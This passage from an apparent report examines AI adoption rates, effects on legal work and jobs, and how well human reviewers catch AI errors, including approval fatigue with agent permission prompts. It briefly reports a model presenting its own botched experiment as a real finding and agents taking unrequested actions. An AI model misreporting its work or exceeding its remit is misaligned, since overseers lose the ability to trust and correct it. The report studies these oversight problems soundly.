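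Large companies reported that their average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of about 40% after inflation. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence can't show what digitisation caused. The companies might have spent even more with paper documents, or their cases might have been bigger. Both figures also come from defendants and their lawyers, who had an interest in showing that discovery was too expensive. This history is good evidence that cheaper searching doesn't guarantee cheaper lawsuits, but weaker evidence that it made them more expensive.

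Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, also expects AI to increase legal work but is more hopeful about the result. Low-income Americans get inadequate help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, so some of the extra work would go to people who now have no lawyer. That work is worth much more than work that cancels out an opponent's.

### Judges and clients

If AI makes lawsuits cheaper to start, judges will have more cases to decide. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts two to five times as much litigation. Arbel calculates that even moving all American spending on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%.

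Earlier automation put courts under similar pressure. Debt collectors learned to buy old debts and file claims cheaply, and the number of their lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Some state courts passed the cases to assistants or ran "judgeless courtrooms" with relaxed standards of evidence. The courts' fixed capacity didn't stop the increase in lawsuits. Like the software company with too many pull requests, they kept up partly by giving many cases less human attention.

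Courts could also use AI, and an early report from Brazil suggests that it has helped judges resolve cases faster. Curl and colleagues don't want AI to replace judges, partly because the US Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts. They acknowledge that their wish to keep people involved is a value judgment rather than a finding.

Contracts have a similar limit because the client needs time to understand what new clauses mean for the business, even if an AI can draft 50 of them in a minute. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. People can skip the reading, as many do with privacy policies, but a company buying a rival for a billion dollars is less likely to.

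### Using AI without permission

Many professionals have started using AI without waiting for their institutions. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of more than 500 American health workers and administrators, published in January 2026, about 40% had come across unauthorised AI tools at work and nearly 20% had used one. Wolters Kluwer sells approved tools to hospitals, so it benefits from concern about unauthorised ones. In Britain, a fifth of about 1,000 family doctors surveyed in 2024 used chatbots such as ChatGPT in their clinical work. Of those doctors, 29% used them to write documents after appointments and 28% to suggest possible diagnoses.

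Lawyers show a similar gap. In a 2025 survey by AffiniPay, which sells payment software to law firms, 31% of legal professionals said they personally used generative AI at work, but only 21% said their firm had adopted it. These surveys are voluntary, and people interested in AI may be more likely to answer. They may also understate secret use, because people are often reluctant to admit breaking a rule.

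Formal rules therefore delay purchases by institutions more than informal use by individuals. But informal use tends to be limited. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a rare disease, but can't connect it to the hospital's records or let it order a test. Informal use also skips local validation, so only the person who asked the question checks the answer. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

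Institutions can move quickly when a tool needs few new approvals and its users can easily check the output. In October 2023 the Permanente Medical Group, a large doctors' group in California, introduced software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Within ten weeks, 3,442 of its doctors had used it in about 300,000 appointments. The doctors still had to review and sign each note, but they could usually tell whether it was right because they had been in the room.

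## How fast are firms adopting AI, and what holds them back?

Survey estimates of AI adoption for the winter of 2025–26 range from about 10% to 69%. The surveys differ in what kinds of use they count and how recent the use must be. Some count a nurse who uses a chatbot without telling the hospital as an AI user, and others don't.

### What the surveys count

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a panel of 1.2 million. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, as Tabarrok notes in *AI and Employment* (2026). The bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the share rose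 to about 17%.

The old question produced at least one false alarm. In *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, The Economist used it to estimate that, weighting firms by number of employees, the share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11%. Use seemed to be falling sharply at firms with more than 250 employees. But *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that, under the new question, use at the largest firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. We can't join the two series exactly, so we don't know whether use dipped in 2025, but any dip was brief.

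The second change, which the title of Willison's article refers to, was to the technology's name. Since 19 October 2026 the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", to comply with an executive order. The new name seems to have made little difference to the results. The national rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the official figures.

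The usual Census figure for AI adoption counts all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that the 18% of firms using AI in a business function last winter employed 32% of workers, though not all of those workers used AI themselves.

Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey workers instead. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tracker* asks employed Americans aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" About 41% said yes in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The highest figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

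| Who or what counts as a user | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, with firms weighted by employees | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US firms whose workers used AI in their tasks | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 23% |
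| The same, with firms weighted by employees | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 41% |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | Nov 2025 | About 41% |
| Firms in four countries whose executives say they actively use AI | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 69% |

More firms have workers who use AI in their tasks (23%) than use it in a business function (18%), which fits the unauthorised use among doctors and lawyers. The executives' 69% is harder to explain, but executive surveys often have a higher share of large firms than the economy does, and an executive may count use by a few enthusiastic employees as active use by the firm.

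AI use varies with firm size and industry. In October 2026, it ranged from 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees to 40.7% of those with at least 250. Firms with one to four employees had a slightly higher rate than those with five to nine. In May, about 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

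### How much people use it

More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

Surveys of workers suggest similarly light use. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI assisted with 5.7% of American working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% the previous November, and that it saved 1.6% of all working hours. The St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED Blog shows both measures rising, though Poleg describes the rise as slow. The time savings are workers' own guesses, and people may find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. Programmers in METR's study, for example, believed AI had sped them up, although it had slowed them down.

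AI adoption is much further along in some occupations. Among scientists, the share of working hours with AI assistance rose from 3.9% to 10.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. But it had reached 12.7% in the first quarter, and a fall of a fifth in three months probably reflects the small number of scientists in the survey more than a change in their work.

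*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of workers who use AI in each occupation and for each task they do. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary, that share is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of tasks. It is at least half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks.

For nearly every task, most of the people who do it don't use AI for it, even when many people doing the same task elsewhere do. Scores of how well AI suits each task explain only part of the variation in use. If AI couldn't do a task, we would expect hardly anyone to use it for that task, so the split between users and non-users suggests that habits, skills and employers' rules matter too. But capability could still explain a good deal, because two people with the same task on paper may do quite different work, and a user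 may find AI only slightly helpful.

AI companies can measure use directly from their records. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for OpenAI's existing business customers grew much faster than any survey measure, but more text doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, and newer models tend to write more. Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* found that businesses using its programming interface handed whole tasks to the model in 77% of the use examined, compared with about half of use through its chat app. Firms that build AI into their own software therefore seem to use it differently from employees who chat with it. Company records also leave out everyone who uses a rival's product or none at all, and Bick and colleagues found that the companies tend to sort chats into generic activities that fit many occupations.

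### Is that fast or slow?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI was spreading slowly, and part of their evidence was its small share of working hours in August 2024, at most 3.5%. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and co-authors point instead to rapid adoption in programming and in medicine, where one might expect people to be most cautious. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about far more capable future AI, but they also think the evidence shows that AI is already spreading quickly.

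Newer figures partly support each side. American Medical Association surveys found that the share of doctors using AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Health care businesses have adopted it more slowly. In early October 2026, 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance (which includes child care) used AI, only three percentage points more than the national rate, and their lead over other industries had narrowed during the year. Nursing homes and other residential care facilities used it about half as often as doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

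Programming is the best example of fast diffusion, because AI use there has become both common and intense. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about half of professional developers used AI tools every day. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the great majority of pull requests came to involve AI. But programmers can test much of what AI writes, undo mistakes and deploy without a licence, so other professions may not adopt AI as quickly.

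AI may be spreading among firms about as fast as hybrid corn spread, and much faster than diesel locomotives did. The Census rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If every firm will eventually use AI and adoption follows the S-shaped curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, these figures imply that b, the speed of the curve, is about 0.5 a year. Going from 10% to 90% would then take nearly nine years. If only half of firms ever adopt AI, going from 10% to 90% of that ceiling would take about six and a half years. Hybrid corn took four to twelve years, and diesel locomotives took 25.

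Two data points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and survey error alone could move the estimate by a year or more. The calculation also counts a firm as an adopter from the first time it uses a chatbot, whereas a farm that planted hybrid corn on most of its land had changed what it produced. The critics are right that the number of AI users is growing quickly by historical standards. But Narayanan and Kapoor's description still fitted most of the economy in 2025 when adoption was measured in hours, even though their original figures are out of date.

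### Effects on output and jobs

Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. That is about what one would expect from such light use. If 50 employees each work 40 hours a week and AI saves 1.6% of their time, the firm gains 32 hours a week, less than one employee's weekly hours. An executive could easily miss a gain that small or credit it to something else.

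The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, increase output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives' forecast is less than half a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, so the people in charge of deployment did not expect a sudden transformation.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better data on jobs for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accountants, programmers, teachers and journalists. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared how pay and hours changed after chatbots appeared for workers who had and hadn't adopted them.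 They did the same for workplaces. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 2%.

Chatbots may still have been useful despite this result. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3–7% of productivity gains reached workers' pay. At that rate, a 3% gain would raise pay by at most about 0.2%, far too little for even this study to detect. Government records of hours also don't show how people use the time they save. Some of it went to new tasks that chatbots created for about 8% of workers, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting students' use of it.

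The Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents became common, but later American figures also show few changes in employment. When the Census Bureau asked firms last winter how AI had affected their headcount over six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Firms might also respond by hiring fewer people, which a manager may not think of as an effect of AI.

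### Firms that reorganised work

If the need to reorganise holds firms back, those that changed how they work should gain more from the same tools than those that only bought them. The Census supplement covered training, workflow changes and new technology investments, which the researchers call operational investment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms with more operational investment performed better commercially, as did firms that used AI in more business functions and for more of their workers' tasks.

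The pattern for jobs was different. Firms that used AI in many functions and invested in operational changes were more likely to have cut jobs because of AI. After accounting for those two factors, the researchers found no significant link between AI use in workers' tasks and job cuts. So AI seems to replace staff mainly where firms redesign work around it, which would explain why light use has had little effect on employment. The link with performance doesn't show which came first, because successful firms can afford more training and software.

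Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used data on more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. To try to separate cause from effect, they predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rate among similar American firms, which its own managers can't have influenced. They found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4% without reducing employment. Medium-sized and large firms gained most, and gains were greater where firms also invested in training or in software and data. The method fails if the industries that adopted AI early in America were also growing faster in Europe for other reasons. Spending on training is only a rough sign that a firm has reorganised.

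*Mapping AI into Production* (2026), a field experiment by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, gives stronger evidence about cause. They worked with 515 startups and showed a randomly chosen group how other companies had reorganised production around AI. That group found 44% more uses for AI than the rest and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. All the firms could buy the same AI models, so the models' capability can't explain the difference. Not knowing where AI would help was part of what held the other firms back.

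Startups have few old routines to change and seldom need a committee's permission, so an established bank or hospital might learn the same lessons but be unable to act on them. Startup revenue also varies so much that a few very successful firms can strongly influence an average.

Employer encouragement also helps adoption. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 83% of workers used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where they didn't. Encouraged workers also reported larger benefits. Employers may encourage chatbots mainly where they suit the work, but comparisons within the same occupations make it unlikely that this explains the whole gap.

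### What firms say about obstacles

If unexpected obstacles kept stopping firms from adopting AI, fewer would adopt it than had planned to. This happened in 2023, when firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months but it grew by only 14%, according to TechInformed's report on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Firms' forecasts have since been accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption in mid-2025 matched what firms had expected at the start of the year. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

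These are totals, so some firms may have failed to carry out their plans while others adopted AI unexpectedly. Firms may also allow for slow approvals in their forecasts. Still, the match suggests that most firms without AI in 2026 had not planned to use it, rather than having tried and failed to introduce it. When the Census Bureau asked non-users for their reasons in the winter of 2023–24, the most common was that AI didn't apply to their business. Some, such as plumbers, may be right, but firms that have never tried AI can also misjudge what it could do for them.

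Surveys by companies that sell AI or advice about it usually report more dramatic results. In *The Work AI Index 2026*, published by the workplace software company Glean, workers say AI saves them 11 hours a week (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026). If everyone with a 40-hour week saved that much and used the time equally well, output per hour would rise by 38%, which nearly every executive would notice. Hinds and colleagues think workers spend much of the saved time supervising AI and correcting its work, which is plausible. But Glean sells software meant to make workplace AI more useful, so it benefits if customers believe both that AI saves a lot of time and that poor tools waste it.

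Consultancies such as McKinsey have a similar interest in reorganisation because they sell help with it. In *The State of AI in 2025*, McKinsey found that the companies that got the most from AI were nearly three times as likely as others to have fundamentally redesigned their workflows. This agrees with the better studies, but managers whose AI projects have succeeded may also be more likely to call what they did a redesign.

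*The GenAI Divide* (2025), from an MIT project that develops technology for AI agents, became famous for claiming that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Its evidence was 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 publicly described projects. A project that saved employees time still counted as a failure if it had no measured effect on profit. Unlike McKinsey, the report mostly blamed the tools, which didn't retain feedback or adapt to the way a firm worked. McKinsey and the MIT project each gave an explanation that fit what they wanted to sell or build.

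### Do the tools still fall short?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested the rival explanation, that AI is not yet good enough at the work. It gave models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as planning research, designing charts and analysing data, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) reports results for six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability. None met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were about equal on the index.

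A score of 82% means that the work met 82% of the requirements, possibly the easier ones, so it doesn't show that AI can do 82% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in an earlier round that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's charts but still produced a crowded graphic where a human designer drew a simple one. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

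These results are good evidence that AI capability limits full automation, because Epoch has few of the usual institutional obstacles. It is small, its staff know AI well, and no regulator has to approve its charts. When a model became good enough, Epoch acted quickly. It dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre.

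The test covers one unusual employer, however, and measures whether AI can do a task alone. A model that meets 82% of the requirements might still save an employee hours. The results therefore do less to explain why so many office workers don't use AI even to help with a draft.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the test began in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is rapid progress, but the best agent still failed on about five out of six projects.

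### Unreliable tools and the need for review

A tool that usually fails can still save time if its failures are cheap to spot. Take a freelance project that needs 20 hours by hand, and ignore the agent's own running time. Under the formula that Patwardhan and colleagues used, trying the agent once saves time only if checking its work takes less than its success rate multiplied by 20 hours:

| Success rate | Longest worthwhile check | Expected time with a one-hour check | Expected time with a four-hour check |
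|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5 hours | 20.5 hours | 23.5 hours |
| 15.8% | 3.2 hours | 17.8 hours | 20.8 hours |
| 60% | 12 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |

If checking an agent's work takes four hours, a client has no reason to use an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time. Either a better agent or a quicker check would make it worth using, so the client could correctly name the agent's quality or the checking time as the obstacle. A survey question about the main obstacle would record only one of these answers.

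Reliability also affects how long the check takes. Someone who receives work that meets 65% of the requirements doesn't know which 65%, so they have to examine all of it. Some faults are also much harder to see than a crowded chart. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The result looked plausible in the write-up, so a reviewer could catch the mistake only by checking the experiment's settings and knowing what they should have been.

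## Does human review catch the errors it exists to catch?

Checking is worth the delay when it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose p is the chance that a piece of work contains a serious error, d is the share of such errors that the reviewer catches, and H is the harm an error does if it gets through. Review is then worthwhile if

p × d × H > C + W

where C is the cost of the reviewer's time and W is the cost of waiting. The table applies this to two invented cases, a product description that AI has written for an online shop and a $200,000 bank transfer to a new supplier.

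| | Product description | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (p) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share the reviewer catches (d) | 80% | 60% |
| Harm if the error gets through (H) | $20 | $200,000 |
| Average harm prevented | $0.80 | $600 |
| Cost of checking and waiting (C + W) | $3 | $50 |

The shop shouldn't check the description before publishing it, even though errors are ten times as common there as in the transfer, because it can correct a mistake as soon as a customer points it out. The company should check the transfer because it may never get the money back. But if the reviewer caught fewer than 5% of errors, that check would cost more than it saved. Organisations usually know C and often have a rough idea of H, but they rarely know d because nobody counts the errors that reviewers miss.

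### Doctors who get wrong advice

Researchers can measure d by planting errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale and gave them suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
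|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence of automation bias, but a poor guide to how often the bias causes harm in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, notes that the planted error rate was far higher than the error rate of real products and that no patient's health was at stake. The experiment also compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), did include unaided decisions, and wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level.

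*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that experience gave fuller protection against the AI's false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable in both cases.

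Reviewers can also miss what the AI misses. In a study Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. The readers' median detection rate for the cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Training may not prevent automation bias. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received AI suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Another experiment found that wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

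Professionals doing their own jobs seem to resist bad advice better than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine relied on online workers with no stake in the task, while the four that found no bias all tested experts on realistic work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), only 3.9% of cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice, compared with 9.0% of the general public.

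*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for specialists. It found no systematic difference between notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help and notes by doctors who didn't, which suggests the doctors weren't copying its assessments, though the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed.

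The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A firm that lets reviewers approve with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject should expect few rejections.

Reviewers may also reject correct answers, which the calculation above leaves out. Sánchez describes a trial with 50 physicians in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on difficult written cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. The physicians who used GPT-4 were asking for advice rather than reviewing its work, but the result suggests that a person who checks a more accurate model can make the outcome worse.

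### Rules that require a human

Governments often allow algorithms in important decisions only if a person oversees them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people can't provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure.

Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by having an employee click "approve". Another fourteen emphasize that officials may overrule the algorithm, but research suggests that officials who do so usually make the decision worse. The remaining seven require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Some recommend providing explanations of the algorithm's output, although experiments have found that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. All these policies rely on staff to spot the mistakes of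 an algorithm that the agency adopted because it predicts better than they do.

Green thinks rules requiring human review can do harm, because they make a bad algorithm look safe and shift blame to junior employees. After a wrong facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the software's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had been careless, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green wants agencies to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the planned oversight work, and to get public approval before using the algorithm.

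Later evidence mostly supports Green's doubts about reviewers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in an American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overruled it, and most did no better than chance. But the other 10% beat it on accuracy and fairness, so a ban on overruling would also have prevented some good decisions.

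In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not the AI discriminated. EU Policy Lab (2025) summarised the results for the European Commission and concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that makers may respond by encouraging overseers to overrule the system too often. That would keep people in control, but some applicants would be wrongly refused a loan or a job as a result.

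### What else review does

Even a reviewer who catches few errors may discourage others from making them. The economist Benjamin Olken tested this on village road projects in Indonesia. Telling some villages in advance that their chance of a government audit had risen from the usual 4% to 100% reduced their unexplained spending by eight percentage points. An AI system may not respond to such a threat, but the companies that sell it and the employees who submit its work probably do. A reviewer who approves everything deters no one, because deterrence requires a real chance of getting caught.

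Sign-off also gives victims someone to hold responsible, but how this affects decisions is less clear. Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation to the judge, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges could blame the recommendation if a decision went wrong. Responsibility can therefore shift away from the official, the reverse of what Green fears.

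More pressure on judges doesn't seem to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

The case for human review is stronger for appeals. Suppose an agency gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. If half of those 50 people appeal, along with 2% of the people it treated correctly, 25 of the 44 appeals will be justified. Errors are more than ten times as common among these appeals as among all decisions, and each person who appeals can say what went wrong. Green replies that many people don't know how to appeal or can't afford to. In this example, 25 of the people the agency treated wrongly never appeal.

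Code review also spreads knowledge among programmers, but AI may be weakening this benefit. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 50% of developers agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new approaches, while 28% disagreed.

These benefits are reasons to keep people involved, but not to make every case wait for approval. Auditors can deter carelessness by inspecting a sample, and appeals come after the decision.

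### Attention, rare errors and repeated prompts

For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 5%, even the check on the bank transfer would only break even.

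Anthropic was promoting an automatic replacement for these requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a mistake. Those who clicked fastest may also have seen the most requests, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. The 97% approval rate that the company reports for normal use is weak evidence that users miss dangerous commands, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one command in a hundred were dangerous.

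Repeated approvals are also weak evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that some approvals come from habit or pressure to keep working. A tool that learns from past approvals could learn to take risks that its user never meant to accept.

People did much better in a study with fewer approval requests and more frequent errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven.

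Another group first set rules for whole categories, such as spending money or deleting things. They saw only 11 requests on average but blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen to be asked each time for most categories, and when asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Cutting the number of requests therefore didn't make people more careful. The groups' tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show why.

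A request may also give the reviewer too little information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request didn't make the command's effect clear, and in 80 the agent had acted without asking, for instance because the user had turned approvals off.

Reviewers also find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe showed this in 2013 by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. AI that sorts mammograms by risk could change how common cancer is among the cases each reader sees, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening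 related to cancer prevalence* suggests that readers may then unconsciously change how readily they flag a case as suspicious.

So the value of review may fall faster than the error rate. If better AI cuts errors from 10% of cases to 1%, and the share that reviewers catch drops from 88% to 70%, the number they catch per 1,000 cases falls from 88 to 7.

A target for review times should depend on what an error would cost. Suppose a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each bank transfer catches 60% of errors. A 10-minute target would lower that to about 37%, according to the search formula that Lijo uses. On each transfer, the company would save perhaps $10 of the reviewer's time but lose about $230 more to errors.

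Reviewers miss more errors when they rush some cases, even if their average time per case stays the same. A reviewer who spends 35 minutes on one transfer and five on the next catches only about 50% of errors across the two. This effect may help explain the problems with drugs approved just before a deadline. An organisation that sets a time target can plant a few known errors to see whether reviewers start to miss more of them.

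### Where future reviewers will come from

Reviewers usually learn to spot mistakes by doing the work themselves. Catalini and colleagues therefore argue that automating junior jobs takes away the training that produces future experts. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. They also describe a Codifier's Curse, in which experts record what they know as training data for the AI systems that replace them.

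The effect would be slow to appear. In a hypothetical profession of 300 experts, who each train for ten years and then work for 30, ten retire and ten qualify every year. If firms stopped taking trainees today, the number of experts would stay at 300 for ten years, because people already in training would still qualify, and then fall by ten a year. If firms resumed training as soon as they noticed the decline, the first new experts would qualify ten years later, when only about 200 were left. Each firm also has a reason to let its competitors pay for the training.

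This is a theory about the future, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how quickly it is happening. They also think practice on AI-simulated cases could train people faster. Radiology shows no sign yet of a missing generation, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

There is some evidence that experts' skills can fade after they begin working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction. In these examinations, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three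 months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than lost skill may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, and the number of examinations had nearly doubled because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed places for people on waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain. In a combined analysis of 20 trials, AI raised detection by about eight points, yet detection with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the earlier unaided rate. This could mean the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it in those trials had already come to rely on it.

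The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention without the AI's prompts, a problem that would be easier to correct. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill and treats the result as an early signal. All 19 doctors had learned to find adenomas before they had AI, so the study can't show how well people who train with it from the start will be able to check its work.

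## Can review be automated or redesigned to go faster?

An organisation that wants the protection of review without the wait has to use less of its reviewers' time. It can automate some of the checking, or have people review only part of the work before it takes effect.

### Tests and proofs

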